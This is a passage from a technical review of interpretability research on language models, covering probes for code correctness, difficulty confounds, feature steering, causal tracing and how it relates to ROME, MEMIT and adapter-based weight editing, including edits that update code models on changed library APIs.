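| Programs used to fit the direction | Accuracy on BigCodeBench | Accuracy on HumanEval |
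|---|---|---|
| Reference solutions and models' failed attempts, same benchmark | 56.7% | 52.8% |
| Reference solutions and GPT-4's failed attempts, MBPP+ | 35.2% | 44.4% |
| Correct and incorrect programs, all written by a model | 21.5% | 42.6% |
| Reference solutions and single-fault edits, same benchmark | 19.6% | 47.6% |

On BigCodeBench, the direction beat chance only when the fitting pairs contrasted reference solutions with models' attempts, as one would expect if it relied on style. However, accuracy stayed at 19.0% when the researchers added faulty programs rewritten by a language model, even though this restored part of the difference in style. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues suggest instead that telling a program from an edited copy of itself is a different problem from judging an independent attempt. The choice of layer also affected accuracy, which rose from 19.6% to 32.9%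 when the layer was chosen on BigCodeBench's own tasks.

The HumanEval results are better evidence of a signal related to correctness. All four directions performed well above chance there, including the two fitted on pairs in which style gave little or no clue.

### Predicting success before the first token

A probe can also predict success before the model has written any code. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, gave 444 LiveCodeBench programming problems to Qwen3-4B and trained a probe on the hidden state of the last prompt token to predict whether the model's first program would pass. Di Cicco measured the probe's performance by AUROC (also called AUC), the chance that it scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

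The probe reached 0.881. Prompt length alone gave 0.657, so part of the probe's success might have come from length. To remove it, Di Cicco fitted a straight line that predicted each number $h_j$ in the hidden state from the number of prompt tokens $n$, and kept only the remainder:

$$h'_j = h_j - (a_j + b_j n)$$

A probe trained on these remainders still reached 0.842, so length explains little of the result, at least through any linear effect on the hidden state.

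Di Cicco also looked for a characteristic shift in the hidden state when the model repairs a failed program. The model had up to four more attempts at each failed task, with the error message in the prompt. It repaired only 20 of the 266 failed programs, 14 of them on the first retry. Twenty repairs were too few to estimate a direction in 2,560 dimensions, so the experiment gives no evidence for or against a repair signal.

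### Difficulty as a confounder

A probe on the last prompt token uses a hidden state from before the model has written any code, so it can't be detecting errors in the program. It may instead detect that the task is hard. Controlling for prompt length doesn't rule this out, because other signs of difficulty remain, such as the topic.

The wording of a task can by itself be a good predictor of whether a model's code will pass. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained similar probes to predict whether at least one of five programs would pass. On LiveCodeBench, the probes' AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.91 across models and reasoning settings. A classifier that used only word frequencies in the problem text reached up to 0.86.

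They also compared how difficult mathematics problems were for secondary school students, based on known results, with how difficult they were for the model. The probes' predictions had a rank correlation of 0.83–0.87 with difficulty for students and 0.40–0.64 with the model's own success rate. For gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the correlation with the model's success rate fell from 0.58 to 0.40 when it reasoned for longer. Probes trained on the model's results still predicted its failures better than student difficulty did. The hidden states therefore contain information about the model's chances of success, but not necessarily about the solution.

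Comparing only programs for the same problem removes the effect of problem difficulty. A model might solve one problem in nine out of ten attempts and another in one out of ten. A probe that scores every program for the first problem 1 and every program for the second 0 has an AUROC of 0.90 over all twenty programs. Its AUROC within either problem is 0.5, because it gives all of that problem's programs the same score.

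Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, measured both for Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b on LiveCodeBench problems with programs in Python, C++ and Java.

| State used by the probe | Qwen3-Coder: all programs | Qwen3-Coder: same problem | gpt-oss: all programs | gpt-oss: same problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token, before any code | 0.891 | 0.514 | 0.720 | 0.524 |
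| Last token of the code | 0.895 | 0.620 | 0.864 | 0.781 |
| Last token when the model judges the code | 0.886 | 0.553 | 0.851 | 0.772 |

All programs for a problem follow the same prompt, so the within-problem scores in the first row should be exactly 0.5, and the small differences are probably numerical noise. For Qwen3-Coder, giving the probe access to the program barely improved its overall score, so nearly all of its apparent success could come from recognising hard problems. For gpt-oss, the hidden states did distinguish correct from incorrect programs for the same problem, but the score fell from 0.781 to 0.623 when the probes were tested on a different programming language.

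### Steering a model towards correct code

One way to test whether a model uses a direction is to change the hidden state along it. Tahimic and Cheng (2025) did this with Gemma-2-2B on MBPP in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few active features from a dictionary of thousands. Each feature has its own direction in the residual stream. Tahimic and Cheng looked for features at the last prompt token that differed between tasks the model later solved and tasks it failed.

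The best error-predicting feature had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.821, and the paper calls it reliable on that basis. But the model failed about 70% of the tasks, so a detector that flagged every program would also score about 0.82. The feature's AUROC was only about 0.6.

They then chose a different feature that was active more often before correct programs and added its direction to the residual stream. This fixed 4.04% of the wrong programs and broke 14.66% of the correct ones. At the model's original pass rate of 29.9%, that would fix about 28 programs in a thousand tasks and break about 44.

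Preventing the model from writing this direction into the residual stream broke 83.6% of the correct programs, against 19.0% for a control feature. The model therefore depends on the direction, but without it the model wrote comments or nothing instead of faulty programs. The direction also mainly promotes formatting such as spaces and tabs. It seems necessary for producing any code, which is different from representing whether the code is correct.

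### Attribution graphs for single lines

*CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analyzes individual lines of code instead of whole programs. The method replaces each MLP in Gemma-2-2B-IT with a sparse set of features that approximate its output, plus a term for the remaining error. It then calculates how much each feature contributes to later features and to the next token. These contributions form a graph, and a classifier uses summary statistics of the graph, such as the number of active features and the density of connections, to predict whether the line is correct.

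AUROC was 0.80 for Python, 0.72 for C++ and 0.68 for Java, compared with at most 0.59 for methods based on output probabilities or changes in hidden states. A classifier trained on one language and tested on another scored between 0.53 and 0.62, which only weakly supports the claim that errors leave the same pattern in every language.

The classifier may also be partly detecting a line's position, because of how the lines were labeled. OpenAI's GPT-4o marked each line as right or wrong, and was told to mark every line after the first violation of the task as wrong too. Later lines are therefore more likely to be labeled wrong, and they also come after more text, which can change the size and shape of the graph. Detecting position would also help explain why AUROC rose to about 0.92 for longer programs. The comparison lacks a baseline that uses only the line number, which would show how much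 position contributes.

The causal evidence is a single example from a binary search. The model wrote `high = mid`, which can cause an endless loop, but when He and colleagues silenced one feature, the model wrote `high = mid - 1`. The model must already have been able to produce the correct line, as in the cases where silencing an MLP repaired an answer. One example does not show how often silencing the feature fixes errors or how often it would break correct lines.

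### The program, the verdict and the writing

A program's correctness, the model's verdict on it when asked, and the process that produced the program are easy to confuse. The verdict may be wrong, and the process may or may not depend on anything like a verdict.

A direction fitted on correctness labels can still track the model's own judgement of an answer rather than whether the answer is correct. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) sampled models' answers to mathematics problems and questions about films, then asked the models whether each answer was correct. The key cases were correct answers that a model confidently rejected and wrong answers that it confidently accepted. Lu fitted directions on one subject using only the correctness labels and tested them on the other. In all eight tests, the directions tended to score the accepted wrong answers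 above the rejected correct ones, with an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.87. A direction that tracked correctness would have scored below 0.5. Lu did not test code, and because the study selected confident conflicts, it does not show how common they are.

Campos and colleagues studied the verdict on code directly. They asked a model whether a program it had written was correct, to be answered with a single "Yes" or "No", and searched for the part of the hidden state that controls the answer:

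1. Run the model on one task and program, called the source, and record the last prompt token's state after a chosen layer.
2. Run it on another task and program, called the base, and pause after the same layer.
3. Overwrite only part of the base's state with the corresponding part of the source's state.
4. Let the remaining layers finish, and check whether the model now gives the source's verdict on the base program.
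5. Adjust which part to copy, without changing the model, and repeat over thousands of pairs.

The part to copy is a subspace, a small set of directions in the hidden state. If $R$ is a matrix with these directions as its columns, the swap is

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + RR^{\top}\left(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}\right)$$

For example, suppose a state has three numbers and the subspace is the second one. With a base state of (4, 1, 7) and a source state of (2, 5, 3), the new state is (4, 5, 7). The researchers used six directions out of the thousands available. During training, they required the base's answer to flip when the two verdicts differed and to stay the same otherwise.

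At the best layers, swaps produced the intended verdict about 95% of the time in both models. This is stronger evidence than a probe can give, because changing six directions changed the answer. However, a learned subspace can also affect the answer through a pathway the model does not normally use.

The subspace controls the verdict whether or not the verdict is true. The models' verdicts were right only 57–74% of the time, averaged equally over correct and incorrect programs. The swaps took place in a separate run after the program was complete, so they do not show that the model uses the same subspace while writing code, or that changing it during writing would improve the code.

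### Which signals survive a new language or benchmark?

Campos and colleagues next trained a probe on the six coordinates of the subspace and compared it with a probe on the whole hidden state and with the model's confidence in its answer. They tested all three on programs in a new language and on a new benchmark. The table gives AUROC for Qwen3-Coder.

| Predictor | Same language | New language | LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench | BigCodeBench to LiveCodeBench |
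|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Is the verdict right?** | | | | |
| Model's confidence | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.552 | 0.669 |
| Whole-state probe | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.480 | 0.516 |
| Subspace probe | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.485 | 0.695 |
| **Is the program right?** | | | | |
| Model's confidence | 0.759 | 0.755 | 0.650 | 0.815 |
| Whole-state probe | 0.878 | 0.790 | 0.656 | 0.697 |
| Subspace probe | 0.861 | 0.810 | 0.642 | 0.815 |

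For verdicts on a new language, the subspace probe lost much less accuracy than the whole-state probe. Probes on random subspaces of the same size scored only 0.48–0.61, so the advantage did not come from using fewer dimensions. But no predictor of verdict correctness transferred reliably between benchmarks.

Predictions of program correctness transferred better, largely because the predictors identified problems that the model tends to fail. Within a single problem, every method scored only 0.58–0.64 on a new language. Confidence, which needs no training on labelled programs, scored almost as well when the language changed.

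In gpt-oss, the subspace probe scored 0.52–0.58 on a new language at the layers where swaps controlled the verdict best, which was no better than random subspaces. A subspace can therefore determine the model's answer while giving almost no indication of whether that answer is right.

### Do these layers match the ones found by restoration?

| Model (number of layers) | Layers tested | Layers that stood out | Criterion |
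|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B (32) | All | 28 | Pass@1 after restoring the prompt |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B (28) | All | 17 | Pass@1 after restoring the prompt |
| Qwen3-4B (36) | 29–36 | 30 | Predicting success from the prompt |
| Gemma-2-2B (26) | All | 16, 19, 25 | Features that differ between successes and failures |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B (48) | 33–43 | 39–43 | Swapping verdicts |
| gpt-oss-20b (24) | 11–23 | 17–21 | Swapping verdicts |

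The first two rows list the most frequent key layers from CREME. All the layers in the table lie in the upper half of their models, but this is weak evidence of agreement because two of the studies tested few or no lower layers, and none of the models in the last four rows appears in the first two. The best layer may also be only slightly better than the others. In Qwen3-4B, cross-validated AUROC ranged only from 0.873 to 0.878 across the eight layers tested, and each layer was best in at least two of the 50 splits of the data.

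Agreement between causal tracing and probing within one model would be more informative, but the two methods could still be detecting different things. In the mistyped modulo task, restoring layer 28 might bring back the request for a power of 2, while a probe at the same layer detects that the task is easy.

An experiment combining causal tracing with hidden-state readings could test whether a model relies on a correctness subspace when it writes code. Researchers would first learn the subspace from states recorded during writing, since one learned while the model judges code may not apply there. They would then take a prompt whose wording had caused a failure and restore only that subspace from the clean run. In a second test, they would restore everything except the subspace. If the first test repaired most of the programs and the second repaired few, this would indicate that code writing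 depends on the subspace. Random subspaces of the same size would serve as a control, and Pass@1 would have to rise on tasks not used to find the subspace.

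## Editing weights and adding adapters where recovery is strongest

Restoring a hidden state affects only one run of the model. To correct the model permanently, developers have to change its weights, and recovery seems a natural guide to which ones. If restoring the middle layers brings back "Seattle", those layers seem like the place to edit. Meng and colleagues chose a layer to edit this way, then used the success of their edits as evidence that causal tracing had located where the model stores its facts.

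### How rank-one editing rewrites a fact

Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes the second matrix of a single MLP. This matrix, $W$, acts as a memory that returns the value $Wk$ for a key $k$. Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps:

1. Place the subject's name after each of 50 short random texts and record the activity of the MLP's neurons at the name's last token. The average is the key $k_*$.
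2. Search by gradient descent for an MLP output $v_*$ that leads the model to answer "Paris". A penalty keeps the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a" close to the original ones.
3. Change $W$ so that it returns $v_*$ for $k_*$.

The third step has an exact solution:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

Meng and colleagues calculate $C$ from the keys in a sample of Wikipedia text, so $C$ describes which neurons are usually active. The change to $W$ is a rank-one matrix, meaning one column multiplied by one row. Of all the changes that make $W$ produce $v_*$ for $k_*$, this one changes the outputs for ordinary keys least, measured by squared error.

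Suppose an MLP has two neurons, $W$ is the identity matrix, and the subject's key is $(1, 1)$. The current output is $(1, 1)$, and the new fact requires $(1, 6)$. $C$ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which means that the first neuron's average squared activity in ordinary text is four times the second's.

- $C^{-1}k_* = (0.25,\ 1)$, and its product with $k_*$ is 1.25.
- The missing output is $(1, 6) - (1, 1) = (0, 5)$, so $\Lambda = (0, 5)/1.25 = (0, 4)$.

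$$\hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0\\ 4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.25 & 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 1 & 5\end{pmatrix}$$

The key $(1, 1)$ now gives $(1, 6)$, as required. A key that activates only the first neuron gives $(1, 1)$ instead of $(1, 0)$, and a key that activates only the second gives $(0, 5)$ instead of $(0, 1)$. Most of the change falls on the second neuron, which ordinary text activates less.

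### Why a successful edit looked like confirmation

Meng and colleagues used ROME to insert 7,500 false facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. The new object became more probable than the old one in nearly every case, and in 96.4% of rephrased prompts. In prompts about similar subjects, where the answer should not have changed, the true object was still more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer made the new object more probable in 87.9% of rephrased prompts, but the true object remained more probable in only 40.4% of prompts about similar subjects.

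The edits also affected related text. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model described him as a physician who worked with Joseph Lister. It still placed the physicist Robert Millikan in astronomy, as before. But each edit works in only one direction, so changing the Space Needle's city and changing the landmark the model associates with Seattle take separate edits.

The researchers repeated the edits at different layers and tokens to find out whether the location mattered. Edits worked best at the last subject token, and those at the 18th layer generalised best to rephrased prompts. Both results agreed with the traces, and the researchers concluded that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

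A successful edit at one layer shows that the layer can hold the association, but it is weak evidence that the layer contributed to the original answer. The formula makes any MLP return $v_*$ for $k_*$, even one that played no part in that answer, and the search finds a $v_*$ that the later layers will turn into "Paris".

The comparison between layers is better evidence, but it uses recovery and editing success averaged over many facts. Suppose half of the facts have broad recovery peaks around layer 10, the other half have them around layer 20, and every fact is easiest to edit at layer 15. Both averages could then peak at layer 15, even though no fact is easiest to edit where its own recovery peaks.

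### Tracing and editing the same 652 facts

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, made the comparison fact by fact. They took 652 facts from CounterFact that GPT-J completes correctly and restored MLP outputs in windows of five layers. For each layer, they used the highest recovery at any token. They then edited each fact at nine layers spread over the model, always starting from the original weights, and calculated a rewrite score from the probability $p$ of the new, false object:

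$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

Earlier work had edited GPT-J at layers 3 to 8, or layers 4 to 9 when counting from 1, as Hase and colleagues do. For many of the 652 facts, recovery peaked outside this range, for example at layers 1–3 or 16–20. The exact positions of these peaks are uncertain because windows near the ends of the network contain fewer layers, and changing the window size moved many peaks. Still, edits at layer 6 worked almost regardless of where recovery peaked, with an average rewrite score of 99%.

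At layer 6, facts with higher recovery were not easier to edit. The correlation was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The researchers also measured how much of the variation in rewrite scores each factor explains, over all facts and layers:

| Information used to predict the rewrite score | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Edited layer | 0.947 |
| Recovery at that layer | 0.016 |
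| Both | 0.948 |

ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so the 0.947 may reflect little more than failure at layer 28. Within any other layer, almost every edit succeeded, which left little variation for recovery to predict.

Other results from the same study avoid this ceiling. When Hase and colleagues fine-tuned one layer instead of using ROME, the choice of layer explained 75.6% of the variation, and adding recovery raised this to 75.8%. When they scored ROME's edits on rephrased prompts, the choice of layer explained 27.9%, and adding recovery raised this to 30.3%, a small gain given how much variation remained. They also found no useful relationship in GPT-2 XL, with a second dataset, or when they located facts by setting MLP outputs to zero instead of restoring them.

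The researchers separately tested 74 facts for which at most three other layers reached half of the peak recovery, because most facts may be so spread out that any edited layer contains part of them. Even for these 74, adding recovery raised the explained variation only from 92.7% to 92.9%.

### Five ways to edit a fact

Replacing a fact differs from causal tracing in several ways. Tracing starts from a noisy subject and brings back the true answer, while a normal edit starts from an intact subject and inserts a false one. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other editing tasks, some of them closer to tracing. With the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", the five tasks are:

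- Error Injection, the normal edit, makes a false answer such as "Sweden" more likely.
- Tracing Reversal makes the model give the answer it gave when the subject was noisy.
- Fact Erasure makes "Spain" less likely.
- Fact Amplification makes "Spain" more likely.
- Fact Forcing makes "Spain" more likely when the subject is noisy.

The table shows $R^2$ for the edited layer alone and then with recovery added.

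| Task | ROME | Fine-tuning five layers |
|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | 0.947 → 0.948 | 0.775 → 0.777 |
| Tracing Reversal | 0.294 → 0.310 | 0.751 → 0.752 |
| Fact Erasure | 0.857 → 0.858 | 0.698 → 0.700 |
| Fact Amplification | 0.880 → 0.880 | 0.424 → 0.436 |
| Fact Forcing | 0.422 → 0.425 | 0.634 → 0.666 |

The largest gain, 0.032, came from Fact Forcing with fine-tuning. The other tasks varied the target answer and the direction of the change without a similar gain, so the researchers attribute this one to the noisy subject. Recovery thus predicts editing success slightly better when the edit has to repair the same damage as the restoration. But Fact Forcing has little practical use, and even in that task, editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than editing the layer with the highest recovery.

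The negative result for erasure is more surprising, because if recovery showed where the weights store "Spain", we would expect it to help us remove "Spain".

### Carrying a fact and changing it

Hase and colleagues still interpret causal tracing as showing where a model's hidden states carry factual information during a run, whereas they take editing to show where changing the weights is most effective. An edit at one layer may override information that five or ten other layers have added. They summarise this hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

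This is close to Meng and colleagues' conjecture that any middle MLP could hold any fact. Hase and colleagues note that swapping a transformer's layers usually does great damage, which is a difficulty for their own version. Later layers depend on receiving the right information at the right depth, so it is puzzling that an edit works at so many depths.

They still credit causal tracing with revealing the role of early-to-middle MLPs at the last subject token. ROME works better on average when it takes its key from that token than from any other. But this too is a comparison of averages, and they point out that a fact-by-fact test would be stronger.

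The best layer to edit also depends on what the edit should preserve. As an additional check, the researchers measured how much an edit disturbed the model's general description of the subject, such as whether the model still described an island as an island after they changed its location. Later layers were generally better on this measure, while earlier layers were better on the others.

### Dormant pathways

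Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, explain how an intervention can succeed at a place the model doesn't normally use. Their explanation concerns patches to a subspace of a hidden state or of an MLP's activations. A small network of the kind they discuss receives a number $x$ and has three neurons with activations $h = (x, 0, x)$. Its output is

$$y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

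In normal use, the output is $x$, and only the third neuron transmits it. The first neuron also contains $x$, but nothing later uses it. The second could strongly affect the output but is always zero, so it is a dormant pathway.

Suppose an experimenter runs the network with $x = 1$ and copies in part of the state from a run with $x = 5$. The two states are $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(5, 0, 5)$.

- Copying the first two neurons gives $(5, 0, 1)$, and the output stays at 1.
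- Copying only the direction in which the first two neurons increase equally gives $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes 5.

The narrower patch, which changes only that direction, produces exactly the output of the other run, although the wider patch, which includes that direction, has no effect. The narrower patch works because it adds half of the disconnected neuron's difference between the runs to the dormant neuron. Someone who saw only the new output would conclude that the direction represents $x$ and that the network uses it.

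Makelov and colleagues connect this illusion to rank-one editing. Like the narrow patch, an edit adds a vector in one chosen direction, and the search for $v_*$ selects that vector by its effect on the answer. The search can therefore find an output that affects later layers but that the MLP never produces when the model recalls facts. This could explain the results of Hase and colleagues, because an edit could work through a dormant pathway at layers where restoring the whole MLP output has little effect. Some successful edits may work differently.

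### Adapters in five models

Labiosa and colleagues studied how to repair damaged prompts by comparing where in the same network typing errors and similar damage change the hidden states most, where restoring clean states corrects the most answers, and where a trained adapter helps most. Their adapters were small LoRA matrices added to the attention modules in five adjacent layers, not to the MLPs. They trained the adapters on damaged GSM8K problems with correct answers as targets.

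The researchers used the ceiling test described earlier to decide which restoration curves to trust, requiring that restoring all layers together correct at least 80% of the failures. Phi-3.5 passed with 100% and Llama-3-8B with 90%. Gemma-2-9B reached 60%, Qwen2.5-7B 67%, and Mistral at most 65%, so the researchers treated those three curves as exploratory.

In the two models that passed, restoration helped least where the states had changed most (the rank correlations reported earlier were −0.88 and −0.72). Because neighbouring layers have similar values, the researchers estimate that each correlation is based on the equivalent of only three to five independent observations. They report p-values below 0.001 for both, but an ordinary test with five independent observations would give about 0.05 for −0.88 and 0.17 for −0.72.

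The restoration and repair maps, which the correlations above don't compare, had a correlation of +0.48 in Phi-3.5 and −0.64 in Llama-3. Neither was statistically significant. Recovery did not reliably predict where adapters would help, but the data also don't show that adapters helped more where recovery was weaker.

A separate sweep measured how much adapters changed accuracy on damaged problems. The table gives the change in percentage points, averaged over six kinds of damage and three training runs.

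| | Phi-3.5 | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers where restoration helped most | 1–8 | 1–8 | curve not reliable |
| Adapter in layers 0–4 | −1.4 | −2.5 | −0.6 |
| Adapter in layers 5–9 | −0.9 | −6.4 | −4.0 |
| Most damaging window | −5.3 (layers 10–14) | −6.4 (layers 5–9) | −7.8 (layers 8–11) |
| Adapter in the deepest window | +0.2 | +1.1 | +0.3 |
| Adapters in all layers | −8.6 | −9.9 | −13.6 |

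The table only partly supports Labiosa and colleagues' conclusion that the layers flagged by their diagnostics are the most damaging places for adapters. In Phi-3.5, the most damaging window lies beyond the layers where restoration worked best, and adapters within those layers did much less harm. In Qwen, a different diagnostic, based on the weights and their gradients, had flagged layers 8–11. Llama-3 seems to fit, but its original sweep left out layers 10–14. When the researchers later trained new adapters, that window lost 12.2 points, more than any window in the original sweep.

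Adapters in the early layers did not help, and adapters in the deepest layers did the least harm. The Mistral and Gemma results add little evidence, because an unsuitable learning rate probably caused Mistral's losses and adapters barely affected Gemma at any depth.

### Why an early repair might do harm

Restoration inserts the right state for one problem, whereas an adapter has to learn a single correction and apply it to every input, including problems without errors. Labiosa and colleagues propose that an early adapter disrupts correct computation in all the later layers. They call this cascade disruption.

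On the same undamaged problems, adapted and unadapted models had identical hidden states below the adapter and different ones in every layer above it. The total difference was largest for the earliest adapters. Adapters in all layers also lowered accuracy on undamaged problems by 8 to 14 points, which supports the idea that adapters can break working computation.

Total disruption doesn't explain the whole pattern, however. Layers 0–4 did less harm than the middle layers in all three models, whereas the earliest window should have done the most if total disruption determined the damage. Across the six windows, accuracy tended to be lower when disruption was greater in each of the four models measured, but the correlations were moderate (−0.43 to −0.66), and none was significant on its own.

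The sweep used only mathematics problems with written reasoning and, for two models, the multiple-choice test MMLU. On MMLU, the only clear effect was a loss of 1.8 points for layers 10–14 of Phi-3.5. The researchers suggest that damage builds up as a model writes a long answer. If so, performance on code might drop as it did on mathematics, but they did not test code.

#### A gain that came from cutting answers short

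In an earlier version of the study, an adapter in layers 15–19 of Phi-3.5, trained with an extra term to keep the hidden states stable, seemed to raise accuracy by 7.3 points. But the evaluation stopped each answer after 100 tokens, often before the model reached the final number, and counted these unfinished answers as empty. This favoured any change that made the answers shorter. With a limit of 512 tokens, the same adapter lowered accuracy by 3.5 points. The longer limit also turned a gain of 11.6 points into a loss of 7.5 for an adapter in the deepest layers of Qwen.

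The same mistake could affect Pass@1, because a program that stops in the middle of a function also fails its tests. An edit that only shortened the comments could then look like a repair.

### Editing a rule in three forms

Traces seem to have led to better edits in *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The study changed 200 rules from mathematics and physics, each expressed as a formula, a description and a numerical instance. One edit changes the geometric mean of $a$ and $b$ from $\sqrt{ab}$ to $\sqrt{a+b}$, so that the geometric mean of 16 and 9 is 5 instead of 12.

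The researchers traced the original rules in four models. In GPT-J, recovery peaked in layers 2–4 for formulas and descriptions and in layers 13–15 for instances. The other models had a similar division, although both peaks came somewhat later in LLaMA-3-8B than in the two Qwen models. The researchers then edited the early layers for formulas and descriptions and the middle layers for instances. They built on MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads an edit over several layers.

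Compared with the best existing method for each model, this raised rule understanding, which measures consistency across the three forms, by an average of 50.2 percentage points. It raised instance portability, the ability to apply the new rule to numbers, by 13.9 points. The figures for Qwen2-7B show how much of this came from the choice of layers:

| Method | Rule understanding | Instance portability |
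|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, each form edited independently | 19.6% | 39.9% |
| All three forms, fixed layers | 82.5% | 50.6% |
| All three forms, traced layers, separate updates | 84.9% | 63.9% |
| Full method | 87.6% | 64.6% |

Most of the improvement in rule understanding came before the traces were used. Using the traced layers then added 2.4 points to rule understanding but 13.3 points to instance portability. In LLaMA-3-8B, the corresponding gains were 2.0 and 4.9 points.

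The gain in instance portability is evidence that the choice of layers helped, but the traces may not be the reason. The fixed layers formed a single block, while the traced layers formed two separate groups. Making the edits in separate groups might reduce interference between them, wherever the groups are. A control that edited instances in the early layers and formulas in the middle layers would test this.

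Even if the traces did help, this would be compatible with Hase and colleagues' finding that recovery does not identify the best layer for an individual fact, because Wang and colleagues used averages to choose layers for a whole class of prompts. The CREME edit for mistyped programming tasks is another partial success, since editing the layer with the highest recovery worked somewhat better than editing a random middle layer.

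### Teaching a code model a changed function

In programming, the closest counterpart to a fact is how to call a particular function. When a library changes its API (the functions it offers to other programs), a model trained on older code continues to use the old version. Chhetri, Fereidouni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs*, edited 140 API changes into three code models. They invented the changes so that no model could have learned them in training. In one change, `max` returns both the largest value and its position.

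After an edit, the model attempted new problems whose reference solutions used the changed function, and unrelated problems whose functions had not changed. The table gives the average share of problems for which at least one of five programs passed. The unedited models scored 100% on both sets.

| Method | One edit: changed function | One edit: unrelated problems | Successive edits: changed function | Successive edits: unrelated problems |
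|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 39% | 52% | 0% | 0% |
| MEMIT | 36% | 49% | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 66% | 87% | 32% | 36% |
| GRACE | 66% | 89% | 55% | 89% |

GRACE leaves the original weights unchanged and stores the edits separately. With ROME, even one edit made the models fail about half of the unrelated problems. Successive edits often left them unable to write code. After repeated editing with a method related to MEMIT, one model only repeated `def`.

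A model could pass the tests without having learned the change, since a program can find the largest number in a list with a loop instead of calling `max`. On a subset of problems where the unedited model had used the original function, CodeLlama edited with GRACE scored 41%, with 13 points from programs that used the changed function correctly and 28 from workarounds. In a further test with ten problems that allowed no workaround, no combination of method and model solved more than two.

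Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly*, studied real changes, such as the replacement of `torch.svd()` by `torch.linalg.svd()`. They checked whether the edited model completed a line with the current function. The results for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B are typical:

| Method | Current function, edited prompt | Current function, different code | Unrelated completions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
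| No edit | 2.7% | 2.6% | 99.3% |
| ROME | 2.0% | 4.4% | 43.8% |
| MEMIT | 6.5% | 4.8% | 91.4% |
| AdaLoRA | 98.1% | 71.4% | 49.2% |
| AdaLoRA-L | 98.2% | 74.3% | 88.1% |

AdaLoRA is a variant of LoRA that gives larger updates to the more important attention modules. It taught the model the current function but changed about half of the unrelated completions. ROME changed even more of them without teaching the function. Lin and colleagues suggest that ROME needs a clear subject to take its key from, such as "Space Needle". In code, the reason for calling a function may be spread over many lines.

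#### Layers borrowed from earlier work

Neither study traced its own models, so these failures don't show that causal tracing identified the wrong layers for code. Both studies used layer 5 for ROME and layers 4 to 8 for MEMIT in every model, following earlier benchmarks. Lin and colleagues justify this by saying those benchmarks had already located the important layers, and they report that trying other layers made little difference in preliminary tests.

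Chhetri and colleagues instead cite Hase and colleagues' finding that recovery does not predict an edit's success. That finding is a reason not to rely on tracing, but it doesn't justify the borrowed layers, because the same study found that the choice of layer can matter a great deal.

Lin and colleagues' own method, AdaLoRA-L, does choose its layers for each function. It scores each layer by the average squared gradient of the loss on the function's name, which measures how strongly that loss depends on the layer's weights. It leaves out layers that score high for all functions and edits those that score high only for the target function. In Qwen2.5-Coder, this raised the share of unrelated completions preserved from 49% to 88%, and it also helped in the other two models. Choosing layers can therefore reduce side effects, although some of the benefit may come from editing fewer layers.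 Unlike recovery, a gradient estimates how a small change to the weights would affect the answer, which is closer to what an edit does.

### Copying weights instead of states

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, address the gap between states and weights more directly. They take a base model and a version with the same architecture trained to follow instructions. They then replace the weights of one component in the base model with those from the trained version, keeping the input the same. If the base model now shows the trained version's behaviour, the change that training made to those weights is sufficient to produce it there.

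They don't score the generated text. From the trained model, they calculate the average difference between hidden states with and without an instruction, such as to answer in capital letters. They then measure how closely a model's state at a chosen layer matches this direction, and call the match $F$. The effect of component $c$ is the average share of the gap between the two models that its weights close:

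$$E(c) = \text{average of}\ \frac{F_{\text{base with trained } c} - F_{\text{base}}}{F_{\text{trained}} - F_{\text{base}}}$$

Copying activations from the trained model into the base model served as a comparison with copying weights. On the task with capital letters, the important components found by copying activations were mainly attention heads in the middle layers, while those found by copying weights were mainly MLP neurons in the early layers. The two sets overlapped little.

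Further tests on this task suggest a reason. Silencing the middle-layer heads quickly destroyed the behaviour, but restoring them in the base model brought back little of it, while restoring the early neurons brought back much more. Sun and colleagues conclude that the early neurons produce the signal and the heads collect it and pass it on.

Within the MLPs, most of the information about which neurons mattered came from the weights that determine how active each neuron is. ROME and CREME edit only the output weights, which write each neuron's output to the residual stream. For instruction following, most of the relevant training change doesn't seem to have happened in those weights.

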